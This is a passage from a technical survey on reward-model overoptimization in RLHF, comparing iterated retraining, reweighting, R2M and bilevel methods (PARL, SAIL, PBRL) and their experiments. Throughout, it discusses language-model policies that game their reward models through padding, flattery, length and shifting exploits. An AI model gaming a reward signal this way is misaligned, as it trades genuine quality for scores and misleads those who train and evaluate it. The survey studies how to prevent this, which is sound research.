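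For RLHF, one can work out what the requirement means for the KL coefficient $\beta$. The reward model's prediction for a pair of responses is the margin between their scores. By the closed-form solution, a small change in the margins produces a chi-squared divergence of about the mean squared change divided by $\beta^2$, so $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is at least $1/\beta$. If margins can reach $B$ points in either direction, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is at most $\sigma(B)$ and its curvature at least $\sigma(B)\,\sigma(-B)$. Substituting these into the requirement gives

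$$\beta \;>\; \frac{\sigma(B)}{\sigma(B)\,\sigma(-B)} \;=\; 1+e^{B}.$$

Even with tiny margins, $\beta$ would have to exceed 2, and with margins of up to three points, 21. At $\beta = 21$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by only about 1.05. The theorem therefore covers only policies on which the reward has little effect. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, and they too conclude that the theory does not guarantee convergence, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. Retraining may still work outside the guarantee, but only experiments can show whether it does.

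The theory gives some support for keeping old data. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on a weighted mixture of the datasets from different rounds, which has the same stable points as retraining on the newest dataset. Averaging the last two datasets relaxes the limit on $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma$ from 1 to about 1.155, under a somewhat stronger assumption about sensitivity. This improvement is small compared with the gap between the theorem and practice.

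### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of overoptimization over several rounds. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which they first fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. They then trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same initial checkpoint each time, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

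In the first round, which is ordinary RLHF, the gold reward collapsed and fell below zero once the policy's KL from the supervised model exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. With the best configuration, the curve of gold reward against KL rose in every round, and the proxy score moved closer to the gold score.

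The researchers varied how the data, the reward models and the policy carried over from round to round. For the data, they tried using only the newest comparisons, taking a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and pooling all the comparisons. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons, and avoiding repeated prompts in the sample made little difference.

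Much of the advantage of pooling may come from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had about 4,000 comparisons, while the others had about 1,000. The sampled dataset also mixed comparisons from all four rounds, but its gain was small. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model alone, so their results do not separate the benefit of a larger dataset from that of a more varied one.

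The configuration that used only the newest comparisons gives the clearest evidence that fresh outputs help. In round four, its reward model had as many labels as in round one and started from the same checkpoint, and the policy again started from the supervised model. The main difference was that a trained policy had written the responses. This was enough to prevent the collapse at high KL, although this configuration had only four seeds. The average gold reward shows no sign of the policy cycling back to an old exploit.

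Combining the reward models themselves was less effective. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the averaging methods performed about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by round four they came close to the result of pooling.

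Starting each round's policy from the supervised model was most reliable. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. An intermediate method moved the starting weights partway towards the previous policy. Its average gold reward improved steadily, but seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

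Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery partly to a loss of diversity. After long training, the policy's outputs vary less, so it has fewer alternatives to learn from. The choice of reference policy for the KL penalty may matter too. If the reference is the policy from the previous round, it already contains the old exploits.

In the three-answer example, the uncorrected policy gives the padded answer 96.8% of the time. If this policy becomes the reference and developers then correct both wrong scores, the next optimal policy still gives the plain answer only 16% of the time, compared with 98.7% under the original reference. If they correct only the padded answer's score, flattery rises to 99% of outputs, compared with 24% under the original reference, because its high score has multiplied its odds twice. Continuing from a policy that exploits scoring errors can hinder recovery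 and make relocation worse. Restarting from the original reference avoids both effects, but it discards useful progress and limits the policy to what it can learn in one round.

Gains became small after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after four. The researchers also standardized the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions, which can reveal errors among the highest-scoring responses that don't show up in an average. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL, most rapidly in the first round.

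Alternating retraining thus reduced overoptimization, at least when the models were small and a gold model supplied the labels. Wolf and colleagues did not count individual exploits, so it is unknown how much the policy moved from one exploit to another. The policy could have found a new exploit in round four and still earned a higher gold reward, if that exploit did less harm than the old ones.

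### Reweighting old comparisons

Labels from people are expensive, so some researchers have tried to adapt the reward model to the current policy without any new ones. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

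where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the supervised model that wrote the responses. Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss on pairs from the current policy. With unlimited old comparisons, the reward model would end up with the best parameters for the current policy's outputs, which ordinary training does not reach however much data it has.

In principle, developers should recompute the weights and retrain the reward model after every policy update. To save computation, Ackermann and colleagues train the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, they retrain the reward model, reset PPO's value network (which estimates the expected reward) and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Shorter stages gave worse results, perhaps because the value network is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.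 Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

The table gives win rates against reference responses, with the gold model as judge. Only the first row averages over several seeds.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
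| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large in summarization and modest in chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate in summarization rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a single run with more stages, the win rate as judged by the gold model levelled off at 74.9% after five stages.

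It is less clear that the weights themselves caused the improvement. Importance weights vary enormously once the policy has moved away from the supervised model. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities follows a normal distribution and the policy is $d$ nats away, then $N$ reweighted comparisons are worth only about $N e^{-4d}$ fresh ones. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 comparisons, which would be worth about 93 fresh ones at two nats and fewer than two at three nats.

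To control this variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A weight of $e^{50}$ then becomes about 1.05, so nearly all comparisons count equally. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The paper does not report a run that retrained the reward model in stages without the weights, which would have isolated their effect.

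The new KL penalty also accounts for much of the gain. Two stages with reweighting raised the win rate 1.1 percentage points above that of the penalty alone, which is well within the variation between seeds. Three stages raised it by 4.2 points, which is better evidence that retraining helped, but it comes from one run. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

### What fresh labels add

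Reweighting changes how much each response that labellers have already judged counts in training. This can help a reward model with limited capacity concentrate on the distinctions that matter for the current policy, as in Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem, which uses a very small reward model. A larger reward model benefits less because it can be accurate on a wider range of responses at once.

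Reweighting the old data cannot correct an error if those data contain no evidence of it. In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives the flattering answer once in 10,000 outputs, so 1,000 comparisons of two outputs each have an 82% chance of containing no flattering answer. After the first correction, the policy gives the flattering answer in 24.4% of its outputs, so 1,000 fresh comparisons would contain about 490 flattering answers.

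Retraining the reward model on new outputs still requires a way to decide which response is better. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples new responses from the policy, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as better than one from any other group. Their implementation did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings they tried. Agreement among outputs may be a poor substitute for a label when the policy has learned to repeat the same mistake.

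Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also use the current policy's outputs without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes a response. An attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M treats the response that the reward model scored highest for each prompt as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. It then updates the attention layer and the final scoring layer with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that makes the scores of responses to the same prompt less even.

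Despite this self-labelling, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 28.4% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Updating only the scoring layer, without using the hidden states, raised the win rate to 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%. In summarization, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but updating only the scoring layer lowered it to 66.9%.

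The hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information that the reward model lacked. Huang and colleagues found that the states of two responses tend to be more alike when labellers preferred both or rejected both. After R2M training, the reward model's accuracy on the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference comparisons, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

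However, R2M has no independent check on its labels. If a response that exploits the reward model gets the highest score in its group, R2M labels it the winner, and the update tends to raise its score further. Huang and colleagues report on only one common exploit, length. That result is encouraging, since the Llama policy's answers were 8% shorter with R2M than without it. They did not count other exploits or plot a fixed gold reward against KL, so R2M may have strengthened errors that the benchmarks do not measure.

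Experiments on transfer between kinds of text roughly show how much labels add. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained reward models on labelled text of one kind and unlabelled text of another. Their method, DIAL, trains the network to represent both kinds so similarly that a second component cannot tell them apart. In a transfer from English legal advice to its Korean translation, DIAL raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68, almost matching the 0.69 reached with Korean labels. In a transfer from short arguments to long student essays, it raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.516 to 0.577, while training on labelled essays gave 0.857. Unlabelled data were nearly sufficient when the same preferences applied to the same content in another language, but not when the task changed. A new exploit is probably closer to the second case,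 since the old comparisons may give no sign that people would reject it.

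## Reward models that anticipate the policy

The goal of the bilevel formulation is to find the performatively optimal reward model, the one with the lowest loss on the outputs of the policy trained with it. To search for it by gradient descent, developers must calculate how a small change in the reward model would change the trained policy, which takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. Most of the work on bilevel methods since 2023 has been on ways to avoid this calculation.

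### The bilevel problem

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, formulated RLHF as two nested optimization problems. The lower level takes the reward model's parameters $\phi$ and returns the parameters $\theta^*(\phi)$ of the policy that is optimal for that reward model. The upper level chooses $\phi$ so that the reward model predicts people's preferences well on that policy's outputs:

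$$\min_{\phi}\; L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\,J(\phi,\theta).$$

Here $\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair of outputs, averaged over the labels that people might give the pair, and $J$ is the objective the policy maximizes. The formulas omit the prompt $x$ for brevity. In PARL, each output $y$ is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), and $J$ is the expected total reward with no KL penalty. For a language model, $y$ is a response and $J$ is the KL-penalized objective of the standard pipeline. The derivation is the same in both cases.

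The framework also allows other upper-level objectives. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a designer chooses where to put a workbench so that a robot arm trained to reach it will use little energy. That objective measures something the designer wants directly, whereas the RLHF objective measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, which may or may not be the right target.

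### Deriving the hypergradient

The parameters $\phi$ affect the upper-level loss in two ways. They set the scores that determine the loss on each pair, and they determine which pairs the policy produces. Writing the expectation as a sum over pairs and applying the product rule separates the two:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\;+\;\sum_{y_1,y_2}\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\,\nabla_\phi\big[\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\big],$$

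with $\pi$ short for $\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}$. The first sum is an average over the policy's outputs, so sampling can estimate it. The second is not yet an average, because no probability multiplies its terms. The log-derivative trick supplies one. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ for any positive $p$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\phi L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\,\nabla_\phi\log\big(\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\big)\big]}_{\text{response term}}.$$

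The hypergradient has two terms. The direct term is the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward model to a batch of comparisons, and the response term accounts for the change in the policy. Alternating retraining uses only the direct term.

Computing the response term requires the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward model. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(y)=\nabla_\phi\theta^*(\phi)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\phi)}.$$

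The second factor is easy to compute by backpropagation. The first is a matrix of derivatives, with one row for each reward-model parameter and one column for each policy parameter. No formula for $\theta^*(\phi)$ is available to differentiate, but at an optimum the gradient of the lower-level objective is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))=0.$$

This holds for every $\phi$, so the left side stays at zero as $\phi$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\phi$, which is called implicit differentiation, gives

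$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J+\nabla_\phi\theta^*\;\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\phi\theta^*=-\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}.$$

Substituting this into the response term yields

$$-\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\,g,\qquad g=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)\big].$$

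The vector $g$ measures how the upper-level loss changes with each policy parameter. The mixed derivatives $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J$ measure how the policy's gradient changes with each reward parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that change in the gradient into a shift in the optimal policy parameters. The shift is larger where the policy's objective is flatter.

The obstacle for language models is the Hessian, which has $10^{18}$ entries for a policy with a billion parameters. Numerical methods can apply its inverse to a vector without storing the matrix, but they need many Hessian-vector products, each estimated from noisy samples.

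### The response term under a KL penalty

If the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, its response has a simple formula without a Hessian. The logarithm of the closed-form solution is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r_\phi(y)/\beta-\log Z$. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big]\Big),$$

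and the response term becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\Big(\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2),\;\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_1)+\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_2)\Big).$$

This is again the covariance formula for edited reward models, with the upper-level loss as the feature. Gradient descent on this term lowers the scores of responses that tend to appear in high-loss comparisons and raises the scores of the others.

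*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) derives a more general version for tasks with many steps, in which the lower level rewards the policy for randomness (entropy) instead of penalizing KL. The formula also requires the derivative of the optimal value function (the best total reward obtainable from each state). Yang, Gao and Yuan compute this derivative by differentiating the equation that the function satisfies, which avoids forming the policy's Hessian.

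The three-answer example shows that the response term can reverse the direction of an update. This calculation starts from the original scores with $\beta=0.5$, treats the scores as free parameters, and assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true values. For the padded answer's score, the direct term is about 0.029, so a step of ordinary gradient descent lowers the score, as it should. The response term is about −0.143, which makes the full gradient about −0.114, so a step of gradient descent on the bilevel objective raises the score.

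The reversal happens because most of the policy's pairs contain two padded answers. Such a pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, below the average of 0.77, so more padding lowers the average loss. Anticipating the policy can therefore reverse the correction that alternating retraining would make. Whether the reversed correction is better depends on the upper-level objective.

### What PARL assumes and what it achieved

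PARL's algorithm approximates $\theta^*(\phi)$ by taking $K$ policy-gradient steps under the current reward model. It then uses the resulting policy to estimate the hypergradient, updates the reward model once, and repeats.

The method assumes that the lower level has a unique optimum. Otherwise $\theta^*(\phi)$ is not a function, and a small change in the reward model could make the policy jump from one optimum to another. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the policy's gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal. They require every eigenvalue of the Hessian to stay at least a fixed distance from zero, so that its inverse exists and is not too large.

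Under these conditions and some smoothness conditions, the average squared size of the hypergradient over $T$ reward-model updates falls in proportion to $1/T$. The reward model thus approaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero, but this may not be the best reward model. The theorem also assumes that the gradients and Hessians are known exactly.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy. Yang and colleagues object that researchers have proved only a weaker form of the PL condition for reinforcement learning, in which the constant can vary with the policy. Even the assumption of an invertible Hessian fails for a softmax policy, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the objective is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. Fixing one score removes the flat direction in a small table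 of probabilities, but neural networks have many others. A KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique as a distribution, but different parameters can still produce that distribution.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a walking task from the DeepMind Control Suite and door-opening and button-pressing tasks from Meta-World. None of these experiments used language models. Simulated teachers compared trajectories according to the true reward, with added noise, short-sightedness and mistakes to make them more like people. The baselines were PEBBLE, which alternates between learning the reward and learning the policy, and a version of PEBBLE with extra unlabelled data.

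Averaged over five seeds, PARL approached the return of a policy trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. The researchers also looked for reward hacking by watching the robots. After 500,000 environment steps, PARL's policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. This is a single example from early in training, and PEBBLE's policy may just as easily have been learning more slowly as exploiting its reward model.

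### Folding the reward model into the policy

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, brought the bilevel formulation to language models. They point out that the Hessian calculation is infeasible at billions of parameters and that approximations like those in PARL can be arbitrarily bad. Their alternative uses the same rearrangement as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a reward $r$, then

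$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every policy that gives the same responses nonzero probability as the reference policy is therefore optimal for some reward. Instead of searching over reward models and solving for the policy each time, one can search over policies and read off the reward. The lower-level condition then holds automatically, and $Z(x)$ cancels because the loss depends only on differences in reward. What remains is a single objective to maximize:

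$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

This is the DPO objective with one difference. DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, while here the policy in training writes them. Its gradient again has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

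The first term is the usual DPO gradient, computed on fresh pairs. The second is the response term, which now needs only first derivatives because the same parameters determine both the reward and the policy. $F_\theta$ is always negative and gets closer to zero as the policy's implicit reward predicts the label more confidently, so the second term shifts probability towards responses in well-predicted pairs. Ding and colleagues interpret this as exploration, since pairs with very different implicit rewards are the easiest to predict.

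The saving depends on the closed-form solution. A developer with a separate reward model and a policy only partly trained on it is solving a different problem. Ding and colleagues give no convergence theorem for the new objective. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a robust version that ranks whole lists of responses in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They show that sampling from the current policy removes the convexity that the objective has on fixed data, even for simple log-linear policies, and they prove convergence only to a nearly stationary point.

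Fresh pairs also need labels. To avoid needing a labeller for all of them, Ding and colleagues let the policy label some pairs itself, choosing the winner with the probability that its implicit reward predicts. Because these labels depend on $\theta$ too, the gradient gains a third term, proportional to $\mathbb{E}[F_\theta\nabla_\theta F_\theta]$. If a pair has only self-generated labels, the ordinary DPO gradient averages to zero and the third term makes the policy more confident in whichever response it already favours, so self-labelling adds no outside information about quality.

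### SAIL's language-model experiments

Ding and colleagues tested three variants, named after the sources of their prompts, responses and preferences. All three take prompts from the dataset. DDP also takes responses from the dataset but relabels some pairs using the policy. DPP uses the policy for both responses and preferences. DPR takes responses from the policy and preferences from a separate reward model. Each variant mixes its new pairs with the original comparisons. Two settings control the share of new pairs and the weight of the extra gradient terms.

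The researchers first tuned these settings on Qwen1.5-0.5B, using 10,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each new response with the preferred response in the dataset. The table gives the best result for each variant relative to ordinary DPO.

| Variant | Share of new pairs | Extra gradient terms | Gain in win rate | Gain in reward-model score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
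| DDP | 0.4 | Self-labelling | 3.9% | 0.5 | 12% |
| DPP | 0.3 | Response and self-labelling | 11.6% | 3.6 | 86% |
| DPR | 0.3 | Response | 11.4% | 6.3 | 189% |

Most of the extra time was spent generating responses and, in DPR, scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The added gradient terms took very little time to compute. DPP could become unstable when the share of new pairs exceeded 0.3 or the weight of the extra terms exceeded 0.4.

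The second experiment used the chosen settings to train Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B both supplied DPR's labels and scored every method's outputs.

| Training method | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 reward-model score | Llama 3 win rate | Llama 3 reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original instruction-tuned model) | 31.3% | 1,508 | 34.0% | 1,434 |
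| DPO | 34.2% | 1,637 | 39.1% | 1,685 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 1,473 | 36.4% | 1,675 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 2,090 | 50.4% | 2,051 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 2,495 | 47.2% | 2,587 |

DPP and DPR clearly beat ordinary DPO on win rate. The results were less consistent on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10. DPR raised Llama 3's score from 8.05 under DPO to 8.61 but lowered Phi-3's from 8.44 to 8.37.

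For both models, DPR scored much higher than DPP on the reward model but had a lower win rate. Overoptimization could produce this pattern, since DPR trained on labels from the same reward model that scored it. But the two variants differ in other ways too, and Ding and colleagues do not report how far either policy moved from its reference.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the response term. The main baseline was DPO on a fixed dataset. The researchers excluded iterative DPO, which also trains on fresh responses, because of the computation it requires. No run in the results tables used the same fresh pairs without the extra gradient, so the gains of DPP and DPR could come largely from the fresh pairs.

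The code in the paper's appendix also doesn't match the derivation. The derivation multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $F_\theta$, but the code multiplies it by $F_\theta$ divided by that log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so the division reverses the term's sign. It also makes the term at least a hundred times smaller for any response with a log-probability below −100, which is common for responses of more than a few sentences. If the experiments ran this code, DPP and DPR trained with a small term that pointed in the opposite direction to the derived response term.

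### Replacing the lower level with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, keep the reward model and the policy separate. They no longer require the policy to be exactly optimal for the reward model, and instead add a penalty for falling short:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big]+\lambda\Big(\max_{\pi'}J(\phi,\pi')-J(\phi,\pi)\Big).$$

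The bracket is the lower-level gap, the amount by which the policy's objective falls short of the best possible. In RLHF with a KL penalty, it equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the current reward model. The gradient with respect to the reward model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big]\Big).$$

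It contains no second derivatives. The response term reappears through the difference between $\pi_r$ and the policy that minimizes the penalized objective for a given reward model, which gives up a little reward to lower the upper-level loss. This difference shrinks roughly as $1/\lambda$, so multiplying it by $\lambda$ gives a finite quantity that approaches the response term as $\lambda$ grows.

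In the three-answer example with $\lambda=100$, the optimal policy gives the padded answer in 96.78% of outputs and the penalized policy gives it in 96.92%. Multiplying the difference by 100 gives −0.139, close to the exact response term of −0.143. This calculation avoids the Hessian, but it is sensitive to sampling noise. If developers had to estimate the two percentages by sampling, even 31,000 outputs from each policy would leave a standard error about as large as the difference. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the approximation error but amplifies this noise.

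Shen and colleagues' algorithm, PBRL, repeats three steps. It trains a policy until it is nearly optimal under the current reward model, uses that policy to estimate the gradient of the penalty, and takes one gradient step on both the reward model and a second policy, which is the $\pi$ in the formula.

The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions and assumes smooth objectives and a lower level regularized so that the optimal policy is unique. To keep the lower-level gap below $\delta$, $\lambda$ must grow in proportion to $1/\delta$ under one version of the penalty, but only $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ under a second version based on the Bellman equation. The two versions coincide when each output is a single action, as when a whole response is treated as one choice, so growth of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ is enough in that case. PBRL needs on the order of $\lambda/\epsilon$ updates to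 bring the average squared gradient of the penalized objective down to $\epsilon$. Each update requires training a policy almost to completion, which would take too much computation for a large language model.

Shen and colleagues tested PBRL for RLHF on three Atari games, with preferences derived from the true game score. The baseline was the original deep RLHF method, which trains the reward model and the policy side by side without the response term. In *Seaquest* the two methods ended with similar scores, though the baseline was less stable. In *BeamRider* and *Ms. Pac-Man* PBRL scored higher than the baseline and reached scores comparable to those of a policy trained on the true score. Shen and colleagues also note that substituting the closed-form solution into their formulation gives the DPO loss on the policy's own samples, the objective SAIL later used.

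### One loop instead of two

The main remaining inefficiency in PBRL is repeated policy training. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty but updates everything at once. Its algorithm trains two policies, one on the reward model alone and the other on the reward model while also slightly lowering the upper-level loss. Each policy has a critic that estimates the policy's expected total reward.

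In every iteration, the algorithm samples an action from each policy. It updates the reward model with the penalty gradient, using the values of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ at the sampled actions in place of its two averages. It then takes one step on each policy and each critic. The critics use the largest steps and the reward model the smallest, so the policies stay close to their moving optima without being trained to completion. The weight $1/\lambda$ on the upper-level loss in the second policy's training shrinks on a fixed schedule.

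Zeng and colleagues also want to solve problems whose lower level has no regularization. Such a problem can have many optimal policies, so they add an entropy bonus and gradually reduce it to zero. They prove that the regularized policies then converge to a unique limit, the most random of the optimal policies.

Their guarantees again concern stationary points. After $k$ iterations on the unregularized problem, the smallest expected squared hypergradient norm so far is at most of order $k^{-1/10}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting this bound tenfold takes about ten billion times as many samples. With fixed regularization, the rate improves to $k^{-1/3}$, and the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many samples. This rate is more relevant to RLHF, where developers normally want to keep the KL penalty. Nested algorithms match it, but they need a target precision set in advance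 and don't improve after reaching that target.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, sufficient exploration, and a PL condition that weakens as the entropy bonus shrinks. They also assume that the policy's Hessian is invertible everywhere, although the algorithm never computes it. The softmax policies in the analysis violate this assumption for the reason given above, unless a raw score is held fixed in each state. For a language model, the method would need two policies and two critics in memory, while PPO needs one of each.

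Zeng and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a 10-by-10 grid, where they could compute the upper-level objective exactly. The upper level set a goal position, and the policy learned to reach it. Their main baseline, Partial SGD, alternates single steps on the two levels and uses only the direct term. It converged to a worse solution than the full method did.

They then trained a small language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. The policy and the reward model were both four-layer transformers, and a rule-based sentiment analyser supplied the preferences. The full method produced more positive tweets than Partial SGD, standard RLHF or a method that estimates the policy's response by perturbing the reward model and retraining.

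### Whether the response term caused the gains

The tweet experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the response term in a language model. The full method and Partial SGD both train on fresh outputs, and their reward-model updates differ mainly in the response term. But Partial SGD is a weak form of alternating retraining. It takes one step on each new pair, whereas the strongest configuration Wolf and colleagues found refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The full method also draws outputs from two policies in each iteration, so it uses more data per update.

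| Study | Task | Closest baseline | Fresh outputs in the baseline | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Simulated robots | Alternating reward and policy learning | Yes | True return |
| Ding and colleagues | Language models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | DPO | No | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Atari games | Alternating reward and policy learning | Yes | True game score |
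| Zeng and colleagues | Four-layer language model | Direct term only | Yes | Sentiment score |

The robot and Atari experiments also compare bilevel methods with baselines that collect fresh outputs, and the results favour the bilevel methods. This suggests that anticipating the policy can help when the task has a clear true reward and no reference policy. The results are weaker evidence about language models, where the policy starts from a capable reference model and most of the danger comes from unusual responses that the reward model scores too highly.

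None of the four studies reports gold reward against KL. In the tweet experiment, the sentiment score serves as a gold reward because the policy trained only on the learned reward model. But Zeng and colleagues turned regularization off, and a policy can earn a high sentiment score by filling its tweets with positive words. A higher score therefore does not show that the text stayed coherent, or that the policy gained more quality for a given distance from its starting point. To separate the effect of the response term from the benefit of fresh data, researchers would have to train the same language model with and without the term, using the same number of labels on fresh outputs in both runs, and compare how gold reward changes with KL.

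## What an anticipating reward model is optimizing

Better experiments on the response term would not show whether the upper-level objective is the right one. In PARL and SAIL, that objective measures how well a reward model predicts people's preferences between outputs of the policy trained on it, and a reward model can do well on that measure without being accurate.

### Easier comparisons instead of better predictions

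The objection has four premises. The first is that the upper-level loss is an average over pairs of responses that the policy generates, and the second is that those responses change when the reward model changes. The bilevel formulation starts from these two premises, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that an objective that ignores them is incorrect.

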